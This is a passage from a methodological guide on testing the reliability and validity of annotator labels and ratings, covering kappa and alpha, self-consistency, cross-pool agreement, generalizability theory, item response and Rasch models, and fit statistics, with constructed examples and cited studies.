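A team can test the reliability of labels or scores by repeating the measurement in four ways, and each can miss a different problem.

| What changes | What a good result supports | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Other annotators label the same items now | Annotators apply the instructions in the same way | They share a mistake |
| The same annotator labels the items again later | The labels are not passing slips | The annotator repeats a mistake or remembers the old answers |
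| A new pool or platform labels the items | The labels don't depend on whom the client hired | Both pools share a mistake |
| The same annotators label new items | The ranking of annotators doesn't depend on the items chosen | The new items leave out the same hard cases |

### Kappa and alpha

Most teams that check reliability compare different annotators on the same items. Cohen's kappa, the chance-corrected measure from the start, can also be written in terms of disagreement:

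κ = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the share of items on which two annotators disagree and D_e is the share on which they would disagree by chance. Krippendorff's alpha has the same form but a different idea of chance. Kappa uses each annotator's own label frequencies, while alpha pools all the labels and uses the overall frequencies.

Suppose one annotator marks 30 of 100 comments as harmful, and another marks ten of those 30. They disagree on 20 comments. Kappa is 0.41 and alpha is 0.38. Alpha is lower because it treats annotators as interchangeable, so it penalizes one person's greater readiness to choose "harmful". *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures for language research, describes the two as equivalent for two annotators who label every item. That is true only if the two annotators use each label as often as each other, and even then alpha includes a small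 correction for sample size.

Alpha also works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, so it suits crowdwork, where few people label every item. On rating scales, it can weight disagreements by their size. With squared distances, a disagreement between 4 and 5 counts as 1, and one between 1 and 5 counts as 16.

### Why fixed thresholds mislead

Two pairs of annotators can agree equally often and have very different kappas. Suppose each pair agrees on 90 of 100 comments. In the first pair, each annotator marks half the comments as harmful, so chance agreement is 50 percent and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.80. In the second pair, each annotator marks only five comments as harmful, with none in common, so chance agreement is 0.05² + 0.95², or 90.5 percent, and kappa is about −0.05.

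Some statisticians regard this as a flaw and have proposed measures that depend less on how common each label is. Bennett's S, which assumes that all labels are equally likely, is 0.80 in both cases. Gwet's AC1, which calculates chance agreement differently, is 0.89 in the second. Kappa is the most useful of the three for a client who wants to find harmful comments, because the annotators in the second case didn't agree on a single harmful comment and the higher figures mostly reflect agreement about harmless ones.

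Many researchers judge kappa on a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, which calls values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and higher ones "almost perfect". But equally accurate annotators can fall in different bands depending on how common each label is. Suppose two annotators each mislabel 5 percent of harmful comments and 5 percent of harmless ones, independently of each other. Their kappa is 0.81, or "almost perfect", if half the comments are harmful, but 0.45, or "moderate", if only 5 percent are.

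Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, note that journals often expect a kappa of at least 0.6, while judgements of toxicity in online discussions typically reach 0.2 to 0.4. They argue that such rigid standards have led researchers to stop reporting kappa and use worse measures, including raw agreement and how often annotators match the consensus.

A single agreement score also doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. With 100 comments and evenly split labels, a kappa of 0.80 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.68 to 0.92. James recommends reporting this interval along with the label frequencies, any missing labels and how the team assigned annotators to items. James also recommends separate evidence of validity, such as a comparison with an outside reference.

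That evidence is necessary because annotators can agree perfectly on a wrong definition. Suppose that in the constructed example with ten comments, three plain comments and all three coded ones are harmful. Ana and Carla both miss every coded comment, but their labels are identical, so their kappa is 1.0. Ana's kappa with Ben, who makes no mistakes, is only 0.44. A manager who used a cut-off of 0.6 would therefore be worried about Ana and Ben's labels but not about Ana and Carla's.

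### The same annotator, later

A label can also change when the same person sees the item again. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched a collection of more than 80,000 language-research papers and found only 56 that measured this, more than half of them about machine translation. Fifteen didn't give enough information to work out how long annotators waited before labelling again, and most of the others repeated items in the same session, when people may remember their answers. Two of the 56 compared different intervals, and both found that consistency fell as the interval grew.

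Abercrombie and colleagues then ran their own test on Prolific, recruiting only people with a 100 percent approval rate. Sixteen annotators completed four tasks of 50 items each and repeated them two weeks later.

| Task | Agreement between two annotators | Agreement with own earlier label |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a text is offensive | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Sentiment of a text | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Whether one text implies another | 58.6% | 72.6% |
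| Whether a phrase refers to something | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| Overall | 66.7% | 74.2% |

People changed about a quarter of their labels when they labelled the same items again. The researchers had deliberately chosen items on which earlier annotators disagreed, so the rate would probably be lower on ordinary items. But an earlier study of hate speech by Abercrombie and others found almost the same self-agreement, 74.5 percent.

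Two annotators disagreed on 33 percent of items, but one annotator disagreed with their own earlier labels on 26 percent. Most of the disagreement between people could therefore have arisen even if they all had the same skills and opinions. A manager who treats every mismatch as a difference between annotators would overestimate how much they differ.

Repeating labels is also meant to separate subjective items from ambiguous ones, as Harvey and colleagues recommend. Annotators should be consistent with themselves but not with each other on a subjective item, and inconsistent in both ways on an ambiguous one. Abercrombie and colleagues tested this in a small experiment by asking two researchers to classify items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but the categories did not explain the agreement rates. The two researchers also agreed poorly with each other, with kappas from 0.02 to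 0.47 depending on the task, so the failure may lie in the categories as much as in the method.

An annotator's consistency sets an upper limit on their accuracy. If an item has one correct label, an annotator who changes their answer must have been wrong at least once. Someone who agrees with their own earlier labels on 74.2 percent of items therefore can't average more than about 87 percent accuracy over the two rounds. Consistency doesn't set a lower limit, so someone who never changes a label could have any accuracy from 0 to 100 percent.

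How consistent annotators are depends heavily on the task. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) describes one expert who marked the grammar of medieval Latin documents. When the same phrases recurred weeks or months apart, the expert's decisions matched at least 99 percent of the time. The paper treats these figures as an upper bound because exact repeats are the easiest case.

At the other extreme, in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each one of seven labels, such as "contact" or "negotiation". The expert annotated each myth three times, with five weeks to ten months between readings. Kappa between readings was 0.47 to 0.73 for where segments began but only 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels, even though the expert had invented the labels. In two of the myths, successive readings often had much the same sequence of labels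 but started them slightly earlier or later, which kappa counts as full disagreement wherever the labels don't match.

Three families of AI models were more consistent in their labels, with kappas of 0.50 to 0.85. Shvets suggests that a model may have produced supposedly human labels if they are as stable as the segment boundaries. One reader of three myths is too little evidence for that conclusion. The Latin expert was almost perfectly consistent in every respect, so a similar test could mistake careful people doing well-defined work for models.

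### A new pool of annotators

Kappa within one group of annotators doesn't show whether another group would give the same labels. Wong and colleagues therefore compare labels across groups with a measure they call cross-kappa:

cross-kappa = 1 − D_o(X, Y) / D_e(X, Y)

Here D_o(X, Y) is how often a label from pool X differs from a label from pool Y on the same item, and D_e(X, Y) is how often they differ when the items are paired at random. Noisy labels within each pool lower this figure even if the pools interpret the task in the same way. To correct for that, the researchers divide it by the reliability of the two pools:

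normalised cross-kappa = cross-kappa / √(κ_X κ_Y)

A perfect repeat of a noisy task would score 1.

They applied this to four million judgements of facial expressions in videos. The annotators, in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur, could choose from 30 emotions or say they were unsure.

| Emotion and cities | Kappa within each city | Cross-kappa | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness: Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51 and 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
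| Awe: Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment: Mexico City, Budapest | 0.45 and 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Contentment: Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 and 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

For contentment, in the last row, annotators in each city agreed reasonably well among themselves, but across the two cities they agreed no more than would be expected by chance. The videos, platform and form were the same, so the researchers attribute such differences to the annotators. Neither city's labels are necessarily wrong, but an annotator from Kuala Lumpur who joined the Mexico City team could go from a good agreement score to one no better than chance without changing how they label.

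Awe shows the opposite pattern. Single labels were very unreliable, and a client judging them by the Landis and Koch scale would probably discard them. But the normalised figure, 0.69, is quite high. It approximates how closely the two cities' average ratings would correlate if each average came from many people. The low kappa reflects noisy individual labels more than different ideas of awe.

Wong and colleagues suggest having trusted annotators relabel a random sample of a dataset, with at least two people per item. If the crowd agrees with itself much more than the trusted group does, the crowd may be colluding or following oversimplified instructions. If agreement is equal within the two groups, the normalised cross-kappa shows whether the groups also agree with each other. If everyone in the crowd labelled like Ana and everyone in the trusted group labelled like Ben, each group would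 have a kappa of 1.0, but the cross-kappa would be only 0.44. The comparison would reveal the problem only because the trusted group knows the code.

Participants' attention can also differ between platforms. In *The Experimenters' Dilemma*, Gupta, Rigotti and Wilson (2021) gave the same economic games to 548 people on Mechanical Turk, 385 on Prolific and 74 students in a laboratory. In two of the games, one choice was better both for the player and for the two players' total, so choosing the other suggested inattention. Among participants who had passed a comprehension quiz, the researchers estimated that 60 percent of choices on Mechanical Turk ignored the incentives, compared with 19 percent on Prolific and 14 percent in the laboratory.

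These figures come from games and are five years old, so they don't measure annotation quality today. But differences of this size would greatly affect agreement scores. Suppose attentive annotators always choose the correct one of two labels and the rest choose at random. With the same rates of inattention, a perfect annotator would match a random co-worker 70 percent of the time on Mechanical Turk and about 90 percent on Prolific. A fixed cut-off of 80 percent would therefore reject that annotator on Mechanical Turk but accept them on Prolific.

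### Repeating published evaluations

Researchers often ask people to judge the output of AI systems, then publish the average ratings. Other teams have tried to repeat some of these evaluations with new people, but often they cannot even begin. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, found that only 13 percent of papers had sufficiently low barriers to repeating the evaluation. Conferences have introduced reporting checklists, but *Illusions of the Gold Standard* points out that authors fill these in themselves and reviewers rarely audit them.

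In *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025) report eight new repeats of six evaluations. They measure how much the results varied as a percentage of their average. With one original and one repeat, this is almost exactly the difference between the two results divided by their mean, with the bottom of the scale set to zero. They call variation of up to about 10% good, 10% to 30% medium and anything higher poor.

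| What people judged | People per run | Variation | Pairs of systems in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| How informative summaries were | 7 | 1.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Which paraphrase was closest in meaning | 120 in each repeat | 4.1 | 6 of 6 in both repeats |
| Readability of questions about children's stories | 5 | 25.9 | 3 of 3 |
| Whether rewritten sentences kept their meaning | 6 | 29.9 | 6 of 15 |
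| Overall quality of summaries | 4 | 33.9 | 1 of 1 in one repeat, 0 of 1 in the other |
| Errors in scientific definitions | 2 | 58.7 | 1 of 3 |

Scores can change without changing the ranking. The new evaluators of the children's stories were harsher, and one system's average fell from 4.71 to 3.85 out of 5, but the three systems stayed in the same order. If annotators' scores shifted in this way, a client with a fixed pass mark would make different decisions, but a client who only compared annotators with each other would not.

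In the original evaluation of scientific definitions, the best system had errors in 16 percent of its definitions. In the repeat, the same system had errors in 57 percent and came last. Each run counted an error only if both evaluators found one, so a single lenient or strict evaluator could change the result considerably.

The project repeated 26 evaluations from 2023 to 2025, and variation was good in eight, medium in 13 and poor in five. Results were generally more stable with more evaluators. Of the 14 evaluations with at least seven people, 13 had a variation figure below 23. Evaluations that asked for simple choices were also more stable, while the two least stable asked people to count things, such as redundant statements. These patterns come from comparing very different studies, so they don't prove that adding people or simplifying the question would make a particular evaluation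 more stable.

When a repeat evaluation contradicted the original, Belz and colleagues had AI models do the same task to see which result theirs matched. For the scientific definitions, the models ranked the systems in the original order, and the researchers concluded that the original was more likely to be right. That conclusion relies on a majority vote among three evaluations, and it could be wrong if the models and the original evaluators missed the same mistakes.

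### New items

All these studies repeated labels or ratings of the same material. None of them checked whether a ranking of annotators on one set of items held on another, although a client who uses past scores to assign future work assumes that it does.

Luck alone can change how annotators rank. The earlier test of 20 gold items had a reliability of 0.29. When two annotators take such a test, the higher scorer has only a 59 percent chance of scoring higher on the next one, assuming roughly normally distributed scores and ignoring ties. With 200 items and a reliability of 0.80, the chance is still only about 80 percent.

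The data from Abercrombie and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how reproducible self-consistency scores are. Their 16 annotators scored between 67.5 and 81.5 percent, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. On 200 items, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about three points, so chance could account for about half the variance. In that case, two annotators would keep the same order on another 200 similar items only about two thirds of the time. Sixteen people are too few for a precise estimate, but these annotators were clearly hard to tell apart by their scores.

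A longer test reduces the effect of luck, but the ranking can still change if the new items are of a different kind. In the constructed example, Ana labels every plain comment correctly and every coded one incorrectly. Dev knows the code but mislabels three of every seven plain comments. The table shows their expected accuracy with perfect gold labels.

| Share of comments that are coded | Ana | Dev |
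|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 61% |
| 30% | 70% | 70% |
| 50% | 50% | 79% |

Ana is clearly better when coded comments are rare, and Dev when they are common. If a client split one long gold test at random to check this ranking, scores on the two halves would agree closely because both halves have the same mix of comments. The client would not learn that next month's comments could reverse the ranking. A second test drawn from later work could reveal the change.

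The CloudResearch results suggest that scores can carry over between similar tasks. Plain and coded comments require different knowledge, so a client could report accuracy on them separately. Ana would then score 100 percent on plain comments and 0 percent on coded ones, and Dev would score 57 percent and 100 percent, whatever the mix of comments.

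## Separating skill from item difficulty and chance

Ana and Dev swapped places in the ranking when the share of coded comments changed, although both labelled the same way as before. A raw score mixes an annotator's skill with luck and the items they happened to get, and it can also reflect how readily they use a particular label. Researchers who study testing have three well-established models for separating these influences.

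| Model | Input | Output | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalizability theory | Scores on items from several topics or occasions | The size of each source of variation, and the reliability of any planned test | A pilot in which the same annotators work on several topics |
| Item response theory | A right-or-wrong mark for every answer | An ability for each annotator and a difficulty for each item | Many annotators per item, and items in common between annotators |
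| Many-facet Rasch model | Ratings, with no answer key | A severity for each annotator, an adjusted rating for each item, and fit statistics | Several annotators linked through shared items |

### Splitting the variation by source

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and others set out in 1972, divides the variation in scores into variance components, one for each source. In a constructed example, a client gives annotators a gold test and wants to predict their accuracy on other topics. Overall accuracy differs between annotators, with a variance of 0.004 (a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points). Each annotator is also better on some topics than on others, which adds a variance of 0.006. The remainder, 0.12 for a single item, covers slips, luck and anything else specific to one answer.

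For a test with n items spread evenly over t topics, the generalizability coefficient is

G = 0.004 / (0.004 + 0.006/t + 0.12/n)

It means the same as the reliability of a gold test, except that it also counts the choice of topics as a source of error.

| Test (constructed) | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| 100 items on one topic | 0.36 |
| 1,000 items on one topic | 0.40 |
| 20 items on each of five topics | 0.63 |
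| 5 items on each of 20 topics | 0.73 |
| 15 items on each of 20 topics | 0.85 |

Spreading the same 100 items over five topics raises the coefficient far more than adding 900 items on one topic. With a single topic, the coefficient cannot exceed 0.004 / (0.004 + 0.006), or 0.40, however many items are added.

Splitting the 100 one-topic items into random halves would give a reliability of 0.89 and hide this problem, as it would with the mix of plain and coded comments. That figure is correct for a client who will only need labels on that topic, but badly misleading for one who will assign the annotators to other topics.

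The client can estimate the components from a pilot. The covariance between annotators' scores on two different topics estimates the variance in overall accuracy, here 0.004. The covariance between their scores on two sets of items from the same topic also includes the topic effect, so it would be about 0.010. The difference, 0.006, estimates the variance of the topic effect. Testing researchers call this step a generalizability study and the calculation for other designs a decision study. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a similar pilot for choosing AI judges. It notes that extra AI ratings take only computing time, while a study with people has to trade off the numbers of raters, items and occasions.

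Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, applied the theory to their own evaluation of eight AI models. Three Bangla speakers rated the emojis each model had used to summarise the same 290 sentences, giving 6,960 ratings. A conventional analysis found significant differences in 19 of the 28 pairs of models. When Sadab and Sakhawat treated the three annotators as a sample from a larger population, none of the differences was significant. Leaving out each annotator in turn changed the winning model in two of the three cases.

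The coefficient for ranking the models was 0.34. With three annotators, no number of sentences could raise it to 0.80, because the annotators disagreed about which models were better and adding sentences would not average out that disagreement. Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that reaching 0.80 would take 27 annotators. Even 27 may be too few. The annotators' disagreements alone would be expected to produce a wider spread of average ratings than the one observed, so a standard estimate would show no measurable difference between the models.

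The balance is different in essay marking, where *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) found that scores became more reliable as students wrote more essays. With one human rater, students needed to answer at least four prompts of each type to reach the target reliability. A client therefore has to find out which component is large before deciding whether to pay for more items, more topics or more people.

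### Allowing for item difficulty

Generalizability theory describes a whole test, but it doesn't correct an individual annotator's score for having had harder items. Item response theory does. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability of a correct answer depends only on the annotator's ability θ minus the item's difficulty b:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Annotator ability and item difficulty are both measured in logits. When the two are equal, the annotator has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly, and each extra logit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7.

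In a hypothetical example, Mona has an ability of 1 and Nils has an ability of 0. The client gives Mona items of difficulty 1.5 and Nils items of difficulty −1.

| Annotator (constructed) | Items of difficulty 1.5 | Items of difficulty −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mona, ability 1 | **38%** | 88% |
| Nils, ability 0 | 18% | **73%** |

The client sees the scores in bold. Mona scores 38 percent and Nils 73 percent, although Mona would do better than Nils on either set. This can easily happen when a manager gives the hardest work to the best people.

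To correct the scores, the client must know how hard the items are. If Mona and Nils have no items in common, directly or through other annotators, the data can't show whether Mona's items were harder or Mona was less able. If everyone labels the same items, the Rasch model ranks people in the same order as their number of correct answers. Ana, Carla and Dev each got seven of the ten constructed comments right, so the model would give them the same ability estimate. *Item Response Theory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) likewise describes total scores as suitable when everyone answers the same items and the newer models as more useful when they don't.

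Other versions of the model add parameters. The two-parameter model gives each item a discrimination a, which multiplies θ − b. An item with high discrimination separates weaker from stronger annotators sharply, while one with a discrimination near zero says little about anybody. The example above uses a discrimination of 1 throughout. The three-parameter model adds a guessing rate c:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

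With two labels, someone who guesses is right half the time. Setting c to 0.5 would raise Mona's expected score to 69 percent and Nils's to 87. But this version would describe coded comments poorly, because it assumes everyone has at least a 50 percent chance of being right, and most annotators do much worse than that on these comments.

The model also shows how precise each ability estimate is. In the Rasch model, the standard error is approximately

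1 / √(Σ p(1 − p))

where p is the annotator's chance of getting each item right. Twenty items on which that chance is 50 percent give a standard error of 0.45 logits. Twenty on which it is 95 percent give a standard error of about 1, which is as large as the difference between Mona and Nils. Easy gold items are useful for catching people who don't read, but it takes about five times as many of them to measure a good annotator's ability equally well.

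Estimating item difficulty can take many labels. In an early application to language data, *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (Lalor, Wu and Yu, 2016) recruited 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to do natural language inference on each of two sets of 90 sentence pairs. It then removed items that fitted the model badly or barely distinguished strong from weak workers, and refitted the model until no more items needed removing. A client who wanted only rough ability estimates could use fewer people, but a dozen annotators would not be enough to estimate several parameters for every item.

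Recent projects apply the same ideas without an answer key. *CleanPatrick* (2025) combined medical crowdworkers' image labels using GLAD, which estimates each annotator's ability and each item's difficulty. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* tested the standard one-, two- and three-parameter models on six crowdsourced datasets whose true labels were known. Like the Dawid–Skene loop, its method starts from majority labels and refines them. On most datasets, its estimates correlated highly with those from the same models fitted to the true labels, though recovering those estimates became harder as the models gained parameters.

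Those results support using the models where the majority is a reasonable starting point. The models are less useful for a client who needs to distinguish Ana, who is better on plain comments, from Dev, who is better on coded ones. With a single ability per annotator, they assume that whoever is better on one item is better on all of them. Multidimensional models give each annotator several abilities, if the test has enough items of each kind. A related model in *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* (2026) groups annotators who share a view of racism, then estimates how severe each text is on that group's own scale.

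### Allowing for severity

Many annotation tasks use ratings instead of right-or-wrong labels. Annotators might rate how harmful a comment is from 0 to 4, or how good a summary is from 1 to 7. Some will give lower ratings than others to the same material. The many-facet Rasch model estimates this tendency:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = B − D − C − F_k

P_k is the probability that an annotator gives rating k, and P_(k−1) is the probability that they give the rating just below it. B is how harmful the comment is or how good the summary is, D is how demanding the question is, C is the annotator's severity, and F_k is the threshold for moving up to rating k. A severe annotator gives lower ratings, so on a scale of harmfulness they are reluctant to call a comment harmful.

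*A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring* (Linacre, Wright and Lunz, 1990) applied the model to a practical exam for laboratory technicians. Fifteen judges rated 287 candidates on 15 tasks, out of a maximum of 45 points. Each candidate had three judges, who each rated five of the tasks. One candidate scored 25 and another 33, but after adjustment for their judges' severity, their abilities were 0.43 and 0.41 logits. This suggests that the eight-point gap came mostly from which judges marked them, though the estimates' standard error of about 0.27 is too large to show that the candidate with 25 points was better. A pass mark of 30 would have failed only that candidate.

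The adjustment worked because the judges rotated between tasks and candidates. If one judge had marked everybody's first task and another everybody's second, low marks on the first task could have meant a hard task or a severe judge. The same applies to annotation. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) suggests three to five annotators per item and warns against letting one group label a set of items that nobody else sees.

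One reanalysis covered 6,312 ratings that OpenAI had collected from 15 people to compare ways of producing news summaries. Its version of the model also lets the thresholds differ between raters, which can reveal someone who avoids both ends of the scale. One rater stood out for this and also tended to be severe. Human-written reference summaries had higher raw averages than every AI model trained on human feedback, but two of those models ranked above the references after the adjustment.

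That would be an important change, but the evidence for it is limited. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish couldn't estimate a joint version of the model, so they fitted it separately for each way of producing summaries. The adjusted scores may therefore lack the common zero point needed for a fair comparison. The researchers call their results a proof of concept.

Differences in raters' severity can also explain disagreement that would otherwise look like poor work. *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments* (Niu, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) analysed five people's safety ratings of 100 chatbot conversations. Pairs of raters gave the same rating only 28 to 63 percent of the time. The paper's statistical model estimated severity at −0.83 logits for the most lenient rater and 1.66 for the most severe. So for the same conversation and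 question, the most lenient rater's odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring ratings were about 12 times the most severe rater's. Yet each person applied their own standard fairly consistently.

A manager who scored these five by agreement might have retrained all of them for carelessness. If the client wants one standard, the people at the extremes need to discuss where to draw the line, but they may need no correction if the client wants a range of views on safety. The severity estimates are only approximate because the model assumes that all six safety questions measure the same thing, and further checks showed that they did not.

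The largest application of the model to data annotation is the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 people answered ten questions about some of its 50,070 comments. The corpus uses the model to build a single scale from supportive speech to calls for genocide. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) tested nine AI models on the same questions and found a fault that agreement scores had not revealed. Each higher answer to a question should require a more hateful comment than the one before, but the AI models' thresholds were out of order for the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, so the five possible answers did not work as five increasing levels. The AI models still agreed closely on the violence question, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76. People had also had trouble with the genocide question, which was reduced from five answers to two in the corpus.

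Severity doesn't measure accuracy, because an annotator with average severity could make many mistakes in both directions, and a severe one could rank every comment correctly.

### Ratings that are too predictable

Fit statistics show how closely an annotator's ratings follow the model's expectations. The most common one, infit, is

infit = Σ(rating − expected rating)² / Σ(expected variance)

An annotator whose ratings vary as much as the model predicts has an infit of about 1. Higher values mean the ratings are more erratic than expected, and lower values mean they are more predictable. A related statistic, outfit, is the average of the individual ratings' ratios, so a few very surprising ratings affect it more than they affect infit. Niu and colleagues cite 0.5 to 1.5 as a reasonable range for most purposes and about 0.7 to 1.3 when the stakes are high.

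Ana and Ben illustrate both extremes. Suppose the model gives each of them a 90 percent chance of labeling a plain comment correctly and a 20 percent chance of marking a coded one as harmful, like the typical annotators constructed earlier. Over the ten comments, the expected variance is 7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.16, or 1.11. Ana always enters the most likely label, so her squared differences add up to 0.19 and her infit is 0.17. Ben marks the three coded comments as harmful, so his squared differences add up to 1.99 and his infit is 1.79.

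Both fall outside the acceptable range. Ana doesn't know the code and Ben has made no mistakes, but a manager might conclude that Ana was copying and Ben was careless. A low infit can mean that someone is guessing what others will enter, as Carla does, but a careful person working on easy comments will also have one. Fit statistics are therefore best used to choose whose work to look at.

The same model gives an expected rate of exact agreement. The manual for Winsteps, a program that fits the model, gives an example with a three-point scale in *Table 7 Agreement Statistics*. Rater A has probabilities of 10, 40 and 50 percent of giving the three ratings, and rater B has probabilities of 20, 60 and 20 percent. If they work independently, they should agree on 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 36 percent of items. Agreement well above the expected rate suggests that their ratings depend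 on each other in a way that the quality of the work and how severe each rater is don't explain.

In one of the manual's datasets, raters agreed 29.5 percent of the time, while the model's predicted rate was 21.6 percent. This excess agreement means the ratings contain less information than the same number of independent ratings would, so the reported standard errors are too small. Winsteps suggests multiplying them by √(29.5 / 21.6), or about 1.17. Forced agreement in exams would probably produce the same pattern.

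Judges can have acceptable fit statistics without rating independently. Linacre (1997), in *Investigating Judge Local Independence*, examined a writing test in which the judges' fit statistics ranged from 0.5 to 1.4, which is not unusual. He checked whether pairs of judges departed from the model's expectations in the same direction on the same pieces of work. The covariances of these departures centred on zero in simulated independent ratings, but none was negative in the real ratings. The strongest link was between the two judges whose ratings looked the most erratic, so an individual fit statistic would not have exposed it.

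Linacre points out that the judges may all have been reacting to something real, such as a student who did unusually well on one task. So excess agreement can come from copying, pressure, shared errors or a real feature of the item that the model leaves out. Winsteps' *Inter-rater and intra-rater Reliability* distinguishes raters who should act as "independent experts" from those who should act as "rating machines" and give identical ratings. The many-facet model assumes independent experts, but a client who wants every pedestrian outlined in the same way may prefer rating machines. For that client, high agreement is a success, even though it makes the model's standard errors too small.

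The hierarchical rater model, which Patz and others introduced in 2002, deals with another kind of dependence. The many-facet model treats five ratings of the same essay as five separate pieces of evidence about the writer, although all five concern a single performance. The hierarchical model works in two stages. The writer's ability and the difficulty of the task determine an unobserved ideal rating for the essay, and each rater then reports that rating with some bias and noise. The probability that rater r gives rating k when the ideal rating is ξ is proportional to

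exp(−(k − ξ − φ_r)² / (2ψ_r²))

where φ_r is the rater's bias and ψ_r is their inconsistency. On a scale from 1 to 5, a rater with a bias of −0.5 and an inconsistency of 0.5 would give an essay with an ideal rating of 4 either a 3 or a 4, each about 49 percent of the time. The hidden ideal rating resembles the hidden true label in the Dawid–Skene model.

Rating one essay repeatedly can give a more precise estimate of its ideal rating, but it can't show how the student would do on another task. *Rater effects* (Eckes, 2017) describes simulations by Casabianca and Wolfe in which the number of tasks had the largest effect on how accurately the model measured students, while the number of ratings per answer had almost none.

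### Which reliability?

A client who fits one of these models will usually get a reliability coefficient along with the scores. *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?* (Lee, 2026) shows how much the coefficient can depend on the formula. Lee applied up to six reliability estimators to each of 889 public datasets of test and questionnaire answers.

The main contrast is between a strict and a lenient estimator. The strict one uses each person's unadjusted score and compares the average squared standard error with the variance of the scores. The lenient one uses scores that the model has pulled towards the group average, moving the most uncertain ones furthest. The two definitions agree in principle if a test measures everyone equally precisely, but they differ when it measures some people much more precisely than others.

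The strict and lenient reliabilities can differ for the same annotators and answers. In a constructed example, annotators' true abilities have a variance of 1. A gold test measures half of the annotators with a squared standard error of 0.11 and the other half, who find most of the items too easy, with a squared standard error of 1. The average is about 0.56, so the strict reliability is 1 / (1 + 0.56), or 0.64. Pulling the scores towards the average reduces the squared errors to 0.10 and 0.50, which average 0.30, so the lenient reliability is 1 − 0.30, or 0.70.

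Across Lee's datasets, an estimated 30 percent had a reliability below 0.80 by the lenient definition and 52 percent by the strict one. Average reliability ranged from 0.79 to 0.87 depending on the estimator, partly because the two software programs fitted slightly different models for rating scales. Sampling error accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation between datasets, so it does not explain the many low values.

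The strict figure is the relevant one when a client decides which annotators to keep by comparing their unadjusted scores with a pass mark. The lenient figure suits a client who uses scores that the model has moved towards the average, for instance to weight labels. If a report gives only "reliability 0.82", the reader can't tell which of these uses it supports.

Lee also found that reliability rose less with test length than the textbook formula predicts. Tests with twice as many items had about 22 percent less unreliability (1 minus the reliability), whereas the formula, which assumes equivalent items, predicts about 44 percent less at a reliability of 0.80. Because this compares different tests, it doesn't show the effect of lengthening a single test. But it suggests that added items are often not equivalent to the existing ones, in which case the earlier estimate of 200 gold items for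 a reliability of 0.80 may be too low. All six estimators also take the items as given, so unlike the coefficient of 0.36, they can't show a client that scores on one topic may not carry over to another.

### When the answer key comes from the majority

Generalizability theory, the many-facet model and the hierarchical rater model cannot turn a measure of conformity into a measure of accuracy. Eckes separates methods that compare raters with other raters from methods that compare them with an outside criterion, and places all three models in the first group.

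Generalizability theory and item response theory can use an outside criterion if the client marks answers against correct gold labels. If the client marks them against the majority, the estimated ability is skill at matching the majority. Ana would then have a higher estimated ability than Ben, even after a perfect adjustment for difficulty. Ben would also disagree with the majority every time coded comments came up. Generalizability theory counts such stable differences between annotators as real variation, so his correct labels could make the test look more reliable while lowering his score.

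Even an answer key that seems sound can count a reasonable answer as wrong, as the sentence pairs used by Lalor and colleagues show. At least four of five earlier annotators had chosen each gold label. In one pair, the first sentence says that a person is shovelling snow and the second that it rained that day. All five had called this a contradiction, and the item passed every check of fit. Yet it can rain and snow on the same day, so a worker could reasonably have answered that the second sentence neither followed from the first nor contradicted it. That answer would have lowered the worker's estimated ability.

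The many-facet model estimates how harmful each comment is from the ratings themselves, without marking answers right or wrong. If most annotators miss the code, the model will estimate that the coded comments are harmless. It might then treat Ben as lenient, meaning too ready to see harm, or as erratic.

Testing researchers have adapted the models to measure accuracy directly. In *Rater-Mediated Listening Assessment* (2020), Eckes estimated how severe and how accurate each rater was when marking short answers in a listening test. The raters were highly accurate overall, but they differed in both severity and accuracy. To measure an annotator's accuracy this way, the client would likewise need ratings that it has good reason to consider correct.

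## Testing whether a score measures accuracy

Clients can also test the scores with labels they have good reason to consider correct. If gold match or majority agreement measures accuracy, annotators who do well on it should also do well on items whose true labels the client knows from other evidence.

### What the score is supposed to show

A validity study starts with how the client will interpret and use the score. Bandalos (2018), in *Validity*, imagines an extroversion test whose makers define extroversion as speaking in a loud voice. The test would measure what they say it measures but would be of little use for choosing telemarketers. Similarly, a client that defines accuracy as agreement with the majority can measure that agreement perfectly and still choose the wrong annotators.

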